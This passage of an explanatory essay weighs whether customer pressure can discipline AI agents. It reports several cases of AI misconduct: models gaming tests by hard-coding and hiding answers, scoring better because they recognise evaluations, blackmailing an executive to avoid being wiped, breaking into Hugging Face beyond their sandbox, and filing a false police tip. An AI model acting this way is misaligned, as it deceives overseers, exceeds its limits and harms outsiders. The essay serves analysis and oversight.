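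However, customers' preferences had also helped cause the fault. Someone who is told their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up at once and discover the plan's weaknesses a year later or never. The button records how pleasant the answer was but misses the credence part, whether the advice was any good. The complaints probably came mostly from people who saw through the flattery, because those who believed it had no reason to object. A milder version might therefore have drawn far fewer complaints while misleading more people. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe called it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

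When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who regarded the older model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The protests show that a developer can face commercial pressure to keep a model that people find warm, whether or not the warmth is good for them. They don't prove that customers wanted flattery, because this wasn't the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and people had other reasons to like it, such as its writing style.

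### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. The title refers to Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, whose name has become a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off. The experiment used two small downloadable models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models were told to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

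For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different life stories, who each compared the versions, explained their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. The trained models then competed against their untrained originals on new material, and another AI checked all the messages for false or harmful content.

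The table shows the results of the second method. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of its contests.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Type of falsehood | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
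| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After training, the pitch praised its soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A trained model's post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the article reported at least 78. Campaign statements also became more populist, which El and Zou count as a harm, though a populist statement isn't necessarily false.

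The paper reports these changes mainly as relative increases, which can make them sound larger than they are. Llama's sales pitches became 14% more likely to misrepresent the product, or about one extra misleading pitch in 300. The increase for Qwen's social media posts was much larger, at roughly one extra false post in 32. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading but gained almost no sales, so the two sales results don't suggest that lying won customers. The dishonesty may partly have been a side effect of learning to write like a salesman.

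Real people's preferences matched the simulated ones in the one case that the researchers checked. Participants chose which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy, and they preferred the trained Llama's to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But the researchers also repeated the main experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. On average, misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but election disinformation didn't change. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer.

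Developers can refuse to supply this kind of training. OpenAI's service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on it. They found no comparable restriction on training a model for sales or social media engagement.

The main limitation is that the simulated customers never received the product. They judged only the sales pitch, so nobody could discover that the case was made of something else and leave an angry review. The chance of discovery was therefore zero, and Klein and Leffler would also expect sellers to cheat under that condition. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might know better and punish made-up claims. A shop that relies on returning customers would have good reason to correct its AI's claims about silicone. Voters and social media users are less likely to notice false claims, because they seldom compare a post with the article behind it.

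## What changes when a tool becomes an agent

A clerk who checked the watch case's sales pitch against its product description would have noticed the invented silicone before any customer read about it. If an agent both writes and publishes the pitch, the shop learns of the error only when someone complains. Most people who worry about agents have this missing check in mind. But the word "agent" covers at least five features, and a product can have some of them without the others.

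### Five features of agency

Letting an AI act without approval mainly makes its errors less visible to the buyer. When the travel company's clerks read every draft, they stopped bad messages and learned how often the AI wrote them. If one draft in five is wrong and the clerks catch nine errors in ten, two messages in a hundred go out wrong, and the company knows that its AI isn't very good. Without the clerks, twenty go out wrong, and the company knows only about the ones that lead to complaints. The company also loses an easy form of exit, because it could reject a single draft and keep the supplier, but it can't reject a message that an agent has already sent.

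When an agent chooses how to do a task, the buyer sees less of what it does and the developer has less control over it. An agent told to keep costs low could search for longer, haggle, threaten or lie. The company using it sees the price it paid but not how the agent got it. The developer has to train the agent to behave well even when it uses methods the developer may never have thought of. Some of the cheapest methods also work by harming other people, so the buyer is less likely to be the one harmed.

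Small errors add up when an agent runs for a long time. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It has a 5% chance of making at least one mistake in 50 steps, and a 39% chance in 500. The buyer may notice that the result is wrong, but will find it harder to identify the step that caused the problem. Long tasks also take the agent into situations increasingly unlike anything in its training, which weakens the developer's control.

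Some models behave differently when they are watched. A tool that behaved well only under observation would still behave well all the time if a person read everything it produced. An agent works mostly unobserved, so its behaviour under observation may not show how it usually behaves. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. Volkswagen's cars also behaved differently under test, but the company had installed software to make them do so. An AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently under test, so it can mislead its customers without meaning to.

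Giving an agent money or accounts has mixed effects on market discipline. Market discipline depends on harm falling on the buyer, as it does when an agent wastes the buyer's money. But a payment card also lets the agent make commitments that outlast it, such as a year's subscription to a booking service or a deposit on forty rooms. This makes it harder for a company to stop using the agent, because it can cancel the agent in a minute and then spend a month sorting out its purchases.

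Even with all these features, a developer still has future sales at stake, because it can lose a customer over an agent just as it can over a chat assistant.

### A knife that decides what to cut

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI differs fundamentally from a tool because it can learn, change and make decisions by itself, which makes it an agent. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a knife is a tool because its user decides what to do with it, whereas AI is like a knife that decides for itself whether to make a salad or kill someone (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026).

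Harari had already made this claim on *The Daily Show*. Margaryan (2025), a professor at Copenhagen Business School who studies digital work, replied in *AI is not an agent* that it was wrong. She defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention, and that monitors and reflects on its own conduct, which she says machines currently cannot do. She argues that describing machines as agents takes agency away from human beings and seems to give it to the machines, when it actually goes to whoever designs and controls them. She wants AI to stay a tool, with a person setting the goals.

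Part of this dispute is about what "agent" means. An AI system can send an email without approval whether or not it reflects on its conduct, so a travel company could accept Margaryan's definition and still have an agent in the sense that matters to buyers. The more useful disagreement is about who decides and who is responsible, and some familiar cases help to separate those questions.

| | Acts without approval | Chooses the means | Runs for long periods | Reacts to being watched | Holds money or accounts |
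|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power saw | No | No | No | No | No |
| Guard dog | Yes | Within limits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Within limits | For one trip | Not normally | No |
| Contractor | Yes | Yes | Weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Employee | Often | Often | Years | Yes | Sometimes |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes | Minutes to days | Sometimes | If the buyer provides them |

The power saw fits Margaryan's account. A bad design or a careless user can cause an injury, and in both cases a person made the relevant decision. If buyers want a better guard, the manufacturer can fit one, and it will work the same way on every saw.

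A guard dog is harder for her. It decides whom to bite, and it may leave the sofa alone only while its owner is in the room. People still hold the owner responsible for what the dog decides to do, so saying that something acts by itself doesn't have to hide who is responsible for it. A breeder's control over a dog also resembles a seller's control over an AI model. Buyers can choose a breeder whose dogs have good temperaments, and the breeder can select and train for that, but can't guarantee what a particular dog will do when a stranger climbs over the fence.

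The self-driving car counts against Harari. It brakes and steers without asking anyone, but it doesn't choose the destination and can get there only by driving. Its passengers are inside when it crashes, they will hear about other crashes on the news, and the manufacturer can send the same correction to every car. Market discipline could therefore work quite well here, at least for the passengers, so the fact that a system acts without approval is not enough to make market discipline fail.

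A contractor has every feature in the table. He decides how to repair a roof, buys the materials with the customer's deposit and may work more carefully when the customer is at home. Customers hire contractors anyway, because a contractor wants to be paid and recommended to the neighbours. An employee has similar reasons to do good work, and her employer can watch her for years before trusting her with the company's bank account.

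Harari is right that nobody chooses each thing an AI agent does. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude worked around restrictions and submitted a sensitive form on a real website, which nobody had wanted it to do. People still remain responsible, as Margaryan rightly argues, because Anthropic's staff had decided what Claude could reach. But her account of AI as a tool under firm human control is better as advice on how to use AI than as a description of how people use it.

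### From the buyer to the model

A buyer's displeasure affects the contractor and the AI agent differently, although the two look almost the same in the table. An employee who lies to hotels risks her wages and her job. Because she wants to keep both, her employer can influence what she does even in situations neither of them foresaw. The travel company doesn't need a written rule against holding rooms in five places and cancelling four if she expects that doing so would anger her manager.

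The money buyers pay for an AI agent goes to its developer. If a travel company cancels its subscription, the developer loses revenue, but the agent has no salary to lose. Buyers' pressure can therefore change the agent's behaviour only as far as the developer can shape that behaviour through training.

Suppose the developer knows how to prevent 90% of its agent's false statements to hotels in situations similar to its training, but only 20% in unfamiliar ones. If a quarter of the agent's conversations are unfamiliar, and false statements are equally common in both kinds, the developer can prevent about 73% of them overall. A small threat from customers may be enough to make it prevent that many. A threat ten times as large would give it a reason to look for better methods, but the remaining 27% would continue until it found them. Shapiro's formula assumes that a safe product has a known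 production cost, cH, but no premium can get a developer to sell a safe version that nobody knows how to make.

Hadfield and Koh compare the developer's problem to an incomplete contract. A developer can't specify a reward that covers everything an AI might face, just as an employer can't write a contract that covers everything an employee might face. Wages, custom and common sense fill many of the gaps in a contract with a person, but what fills the gaps in an AI's training is less clear. Hadfield and Koh mention an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code. After this training, the model also suggested that a user having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin, which the original model had not done.

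*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a commercial example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Some users reported that it then hid these answers in other files. Neither Anthropic nor its customers had asked for this. The page attributes this to training methods that reward successful cheating, and concludes that engineers can't produce docile tools just by wanting them.

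That conclusion is too strong if it means that developers can do nothing, because later Claude models cheated much less. But despite its good intentions and pressure from customers, the company still released a model with a fault that annoyed the people paying for it.

Wages don't perfectly control people either. They can work only while people want the pay more than what they could get by other means. At Davos, Harari told the story of Vortigern, a British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight off the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries liked the country and took it over.

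A buyer also can't give an AI an employee's motives simply by threatening to replace it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied invented scenarios in which an AI handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to have the AI wiped. Some models responded by blackmailing him. The threat of replacement, which is supposed to keep employees honest, prompted the misconduct. The researchers think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in fiction, so the blackmail doesn't mean that the models feared for their lives.

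### What a developer can do that an employer can't

A good counterargument is that a developer can change what its model is disposed to do, while an employer can reward, warn or dismiss a worker. The developer can put the same model through thousands of invented situations, read much of its written reasoning and examine its internal workings. Researchers have also suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of being tested, which a manager can't do with an employee who behaves well only when watched. A developer can supply an improved model to all its customers at once, whereas a firm with 10,000 human clerks would have to retrain each of them.

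Hadfield and Koh add that most people dislike work, whereas developers could in theory design an AI's rewards so that it never shirks. Employers spend a lot on supervision and bonuses to keep people from shirking. The lack of a wage can also be an advantage, because an agent that doesn't want money has no reason to steal it for personal spending.

Retraining can also be quick when the fault is well understood. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, searched the research literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, measured the results and tried again. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a test the agents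 had not used, to longer simulated conversations and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also did better than 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

This is encouraging for market discipline, because a developer that can fix a fault cheaply needs only modest pressure from customers to do so. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public tests can measure. A developer has no test score to improve when its agent misleads hotels in a way nobody has noticed.

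#### Training that carried over

Kutasov and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, studied whether training changes behaviour in situations unlike the training itself. They wanted to know why the Claude 4 models had gone wrong in the blackmail tests. Their main explanation is that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of the model using software tools to act. This had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but some of the good behaviour it taught did not carry over when the same model became an agent.

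The researchers tested several remedies, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI resisted the temptation was the obvious remedy, but worked surprisingly badly. Training worked better when the AI in the examples also explained the values behind its choice.

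| Examples used in training | Amount of training text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resists them and explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

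In the conversations in the last row, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asked Claude for advice. The dilemma was the user's, and Claude had no opportunity to act. Yet training on these conversations improved Claude's behaviour as an agent as much as training on 28 times as much text about situations close to the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave), the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

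The advice also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training on scenarios close to the test did not improve results on such audits, even when it nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test. Anthropic had trained its commercial model Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which received the newer kinds of training.

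Other indirect methods helped too. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat exercises helped a little, even though the exercises didn't require the tools.

These results support the reply that developers can shape how an agent behaves in situations they didn't anticipate. But the results come mostly from small and medium-sized models, and from a few invented scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

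#### Training that didn't

A less optimistic assessment came from the same company seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models.

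He also reports that researchers often look for problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and that this method is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can still examine a model's internal activity directly, and Lindsey's team is putting more effort into that. But a developer's advantage over an employer shrinks if the model no longer writes down what it is doing.

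The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carried over to a particular kind of misbehaviour, while others hardly carried over at all. Lindsey was describing how such training often turns out. In practice, a developer may not know which kind of training it has used until the agent meets an unfamiliar situation.

Market pressure may even favour the narrow kind. Customers complain about specific incidents, such as an agent that deleted a folder or booked the wrong month. The quickest response is to train the model on similar incidents until it stops making the mistake. This satisfies the customers and improves the test score, but the model may behave no better elsewhere. A developer that understands this can invest in broader training, as Anthropic did after Claude 4, but its customers would have trouble telling which kind they had paid for.

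This degree of control may not last. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones.

### Why buyers want autonomy anyway

If a person's approval makes AI safer, developers could sell tools instead of agents. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something like this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He thought the institute, which worked on the dangers of very powerful AI, had neglected the difference between tools and agents.

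Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like it can ask for another. He said that software of this kind calculates which action would best achieve some result and then presents the answer to a person. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the action itself. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, he expected that even an extremely capable AI could run as a tool. He thought it would be very useful and much safer than an agent, because deceiving people would serve no purpose in software that only displays its conclusions.

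The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Karnofsky's proposal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues on economic grounds that people accept advice only as a substitute, until something can do the whole job for them. A driver, for example, would rather be taken to the destination than be given good directions.

Human checks also limit how much a faster AI can speed up a process. If a person's check takes up a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. When checking takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Suppose the travel company's AI needs two minutes to draft a reply and a clerk needs one minute to check it. A new model that drafts in six seconds cuts the total from 180 seconds to 66, and the clerk's check now takes up 91% of that time. An even faster model could save at most another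 six seconds, while removing the check would make the process eleven times as fast.

The financial calculation changes in the same way. At the wages assumed earlier, a clerk's one-minute check of a draft costs €0.40. Suppose that an uncaught mistake costs the company €30 on average. A clerk who catches every mistake then saves the company €6 per message when one draft in five is wrong, but only €0.06 when one in 500 is wrong. At the lower error rate, the check costs more than it saves, so a sensible manager will stop it.

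By improving tools, market discipline gives buyers a reason to turn them into agents. As competition makes the drafts more reliable, checking them starts to seem wasteful, and the company stops. In making that decision, it counts the mistakes it has seen and paid for, but not rare disasters that haven't happened yet or any costs to the hotels.

Gwern doubts that checking would stay useful even if buyers kept paying for it. People who approve a machine's suggestions all day lose the skill to judge them, like drivers who follow their satnav without thinking. In "advanced chess", for example, a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the humans left most of the play to the computer but still helped a lot by choosing among its suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games,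 and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. In such cases, removing the human may make the system more reliable. But a chess player learns the result at the end of the game, while the travel company may never learn what its agent told the hotels.

Tool AI is also less safe than Karnofsky suggested if the user relies too much on the tool's summary. Even without any intent to deceive, an AI can recommend a cheap hotel and leave out its terrible refund terms, and a busy clerk will click "approve".

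Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which information to look up, which experiment to run or how long to think can learn more from the same effort. An agent can also do anything a tool can do, by only giving advice. This assumes that the agent has learned when to do nothing. An agent that is very good at finding rooms but can't tell when to leave a booking alone may be worth less to a travel company than a less intelligent tool.

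Gwern expected regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to adopt them would always remain. The market has moved in that direction. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that users want agents and investors are excited about them. Rivalry between buyers adds to the demand. If a competitor's agent can reserve the last room in Lisbon within seconds, a travel company that waits for a clerk will lose it.

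Karnofsky's technical point has held up better than his forecast. A customer can still configure most agents to propose an action and wait for approval, so tool AI is easy to buy. Customers often choose not to use it, because it takes up their time every day and its protection is hard to see.

### What Hanson's remark requires

In his Quillette essay, Hanson remarks that it matters little when tools turn into conscious agents. He may well be right if he means only consciousness, since no step in the chain from buyer to developer to model depends on whether the model has experiences. But if the remark also covers AI systems that act without approval, it holds only if several other things are true.

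Developers and customers would still have to choose, at least roughly, the values behind an AI's actions in unforeseen situations. The advice experiments suggest that this is possible, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that it often fails. Models would also have to behave in tests much as they do in use, because Hanson relies on testing to reveal bad values before they do damage. Sonnet 4.5's hidden 8% is a reason to doubt that they will. Finally, developers and customers would still have to bear the consequences of most mistakes, even though an agent deals directly with people who are neither.

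Hanson also needs a substitute for the incentives that restrain people. He argues that threats of legal punishment and social disapproval do more than altruism to stop most people from breaking the law or seizing each other's property. If he is right about people, AI agents are harder to control, because a fine or a prison sentence won't deter a system that doesn't mind losing money or liberty. Its training has to restrain it, or the law has to punish someone who can change the training. Hanson expects AIs to think and act roughly as humans do, because they will have to fit into jobs designed for humans. That is plausible for models that learned from human writing. But human writing includes many stories about treacherous machines, and Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 was imitating those when it turned to blackmail.

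In economics, an agency rent is what a self-serving manager gains at the owners' expense. Some people fear that AIs will collect larger rents as they become more intelligent than their owners. Hanson replies that the economic literature does not support this. But that literature is mostly about human managers, who are not vastly more intelligent than their shareholders and who usually have something they would hate to lose.

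## Harm to people who are not customers

Shareholders whose managers put their own interests first can sell their shares, and a customer whose AI agent wastes money can cancel it. A hotel misled by the travel company's agent has nothing to sell or cancel, because it never bought anything. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

### A saving of 10 and a harm of 30

Suppose the travel company can choose between two booking agents that do the same work. The careless one saves the company €10 a month because it checks less and holds more rooms than it needs. It also causes an average of €30 a month in harm, mostly to hotels that turn other guests away and then have empty rooms. Choosing the careless agent leaves the company €10 a month better off but everyone combined €20 a month worse off.

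What the company prefers depends on how much of the harm comes back to it. If it bears a share s of the €30, it prefers the careful agent only when

30s > 10, or s > 1/3

If only a tenth of the hotels' losses comes back to the company, perhaps because a traveller occasionally finds her room gone, the careless agent costs the company €3 and saves it €10. Better information wouldn't change the company's choice, because it could read a complete record of what the agent did to the hotels and still renew the subscription. A developer that sold only the careful version would lose this customer to a less careful rival.

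The company also has to recognise that the agent caused its losses. If it traces only half of them to the agent, it won't switch unless it bears more than two-thirds of the harm.

In principle, the hotels could pay the company to fix the problem. The change would gain them €30 a month and cost the company €10, so a payment of €20 would leave both sides better off. A single large hotel might make such a deal, but 300 hotels that each lose 10 cents a month will not, and most of them won't know which agent caused the loss.

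Hotels can also demand deposits or refuse bookings from companies that cancel too often. This shifts some of the harm back onto the buyer, possibly raising the buyer's share above the one-third threshold. But it works only for outsiders who deal with the buyer repeatedly and can tell who harmed them.

### What happens when nobody approves each step

The travel company had clerks read the AI's drafts to protect itself, but the clerks also protected the hotels. A clerk may refuse to tell a hotel about a made-up cheaper offer because she dislikes lying or her name is on the email. When the company stops checking messages because checks cost more than they save, the hotels lose that protection without having a say in the decision.

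An agent can also deal with far more outsiders than a clerk can. Suppose clerks handle 100 requests a day and contact two hotels about each, and one contact in 1,000 does some harm. They then harm a hotel about once every five days. An agent that handles the same requests but contacts 20 hotels about each, at almost no extra cost, harms about two hotels a day, even if it is as careful as the clerks in each message.

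Some buyers will want a ruthless agent. If inventing rival offers cuts room prices by 4%, a company that spends €200,000 a month on rooms saves €8,000 a month. Nobody has to ask the agent to lie. A manager can tell it to keep costs low, see that it does, and never read its messages. With a human employee, the manager would have to drop hints, and the employee might refuse or tell someone. Once one travel company passes its savings on to travellers, its competitors have to find similar savings or lose business, which puts pressure even on companies that would have preferred an honest agent.

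Developers can train their models to refuse requests that would harm other people. But each refusal makes the product slightly worse for the paying customer, whereas preventing deleted files and invented facts makes it better.

### Garages that passed dirty cars

Vehicle emissions tests offer evidence of what happens when customers want something that harms other people. New York State requires cars to pass these tests but leaves the testing to private garages, petrol stations and dealers. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can by letting their cars pass.

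Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They had no direct record of cheating, so they checked whether facilities with more competitors within 0.2 miles passed cars more often, after allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood.

Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points on average. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that slightly more than one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until there were about six competitors.

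Higher pass rates could have innocent explanations, such as garages in busy areas being better at repairs. The researchers therefore compared groups of cars and garages where the temptation to cheat differed.

| Group | Change in pass rate per extra competitor (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars built in 1996–2000, whose tests were easier to manipulate | +0.25 |
| Cars built in 2001 or later | About zero |
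| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | No significant change |
| Established facilities | +0.07 |
| Facilities in their first year | At least +0.22 |
| Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |

Cheating explains the pattern much better than good repairs do. Organisations that tested their own fleets had no customers to please, and their pass rates didn't rise when other garages were nearby. New garages, about three-quarters of which closed within two years, responded most strongly to competition. The researchers had also found that owners of luxury cars were less likely than other drivers to switch garages, so garages had less reason to be lenient with them.

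Being able to switch sellers protects people who buy juice or painkillers, but in car inspections it made the product worse for everyone else. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing a customer was expensive for a garage, since servicing and repairing a car such as a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year. Competition had this effect even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 overt and covert audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

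The study has limits as a guide to AI agents. The average effect was small, and because prices were fixed, garages could not compete on price, the most obvious legal way to do so. Drivers also wanted the pass itself, while the travel company wants cheap rooms and might be equally happy with an agent that found them honestly. Large AI developers also have more to lose than a new garage. But the study shows that the mechanism can work without bad intentions from buyers, since most of the drivers presumably just wanted to keep their cars on the road.

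Harm to people outside a trade is an externality, a form of market failure, which means that voluntary trade leaves people worse off overall than they could be. AI tools already cause such harm. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that criminals use AI-generated content for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but find little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. They also note that most of what developers do to manage risk is still voluntary. Scam victims therefore depend largely on precautions that the developer's customers did not ask for and whose benefits nobody can measure well.

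### The break-in at Hugging Face

A scammer at least has to buy or download a model, so the developer can decide whom to serve and what to release. In July 2026, AI models harmed a company without any customer asking them to do anything. During an internal OpenAI test of their hacking skills, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

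*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reconstructs most of the dates. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) adds the warnings that came before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet when they aren't allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
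| 9–13 July | The models attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose AI was behind it |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI employees begin to see signs that an agent has escaped its test |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the models also used four accounts on other services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

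Hugging Face detected the attack with its own security system, which uses AI to distinguish real threats from routine activity. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff were unaware of the attack for several days. OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but also that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by the time the two companies spoke.

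The damage was serious but limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company had to rebuild machines, bring in outside specialists and advise users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI's later report showed that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a computing company. OpenAI was a victim too, because its agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored in its own systems.

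While investigating, Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions with commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, instead. Such refusals exist largely to protect outsiders from a developer's customers, but here they hindered Hugging Face, an outsider that needed help.

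Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's users could build better cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reports that OpenAI pointed instead to a review with outside advisers and promised a technical report.

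Hugging Face did get the report, as well as help with its investigation and a place in a programme that gives trusted organisations access to OpenAI's cybersecurity capabilities. Some of this was useful, but OpenAI chose what to offer. Hugging Face's main leverage was publicity, whereas a large customer in the same position could have threatened not to renew its contract.

### Claude's false tip to the police

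Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached outsiders. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

Anthropic's report of 9 October covered a wider range of unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one of them. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The company told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't mention ordinary forms.

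One of the pages had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. Claude wrote that it might have information about the case, adding "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer. The message went to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It was marked as spam and never reached an investigator, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

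Other Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers, or got around restrictions to take data that a website charged for. Taking paid data for free is an ordinary externality, because it harms the website but might have pleased a customer who needed the data. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

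### Systems that nobody buys

Customers have no direct say over an AI system that its developer uses only internally, and may not know it exists. OpenAI found in its technical report that an internal research model was the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face. The company never intended to release that model, and has since deactivated it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a commercial product, but OpenAI was testing it without the safeguards in the version it sells to customers.

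A developer that uses its own model is both buyer and seller, so the 10-and-30 calculation applies to it directly. Letting a test continue saves time and produces results, while some of the risk falls on whoever owns the servers the model might reach. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the alert didn't justify stopping the evaluation. They probably didn't knowingly put their own interests ahead of Hugging Face's, because they don't seem to have realised what could happen. But a company has less reason to look hard for dangers that would mostly hurt somebody else.

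Rules written for products may also miss internal systems. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the breach. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued in an opinion piece that oversight must go beyond pre-release tests and cover the advanced systems that companies use internally (summarised in CSET's *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, 2026).

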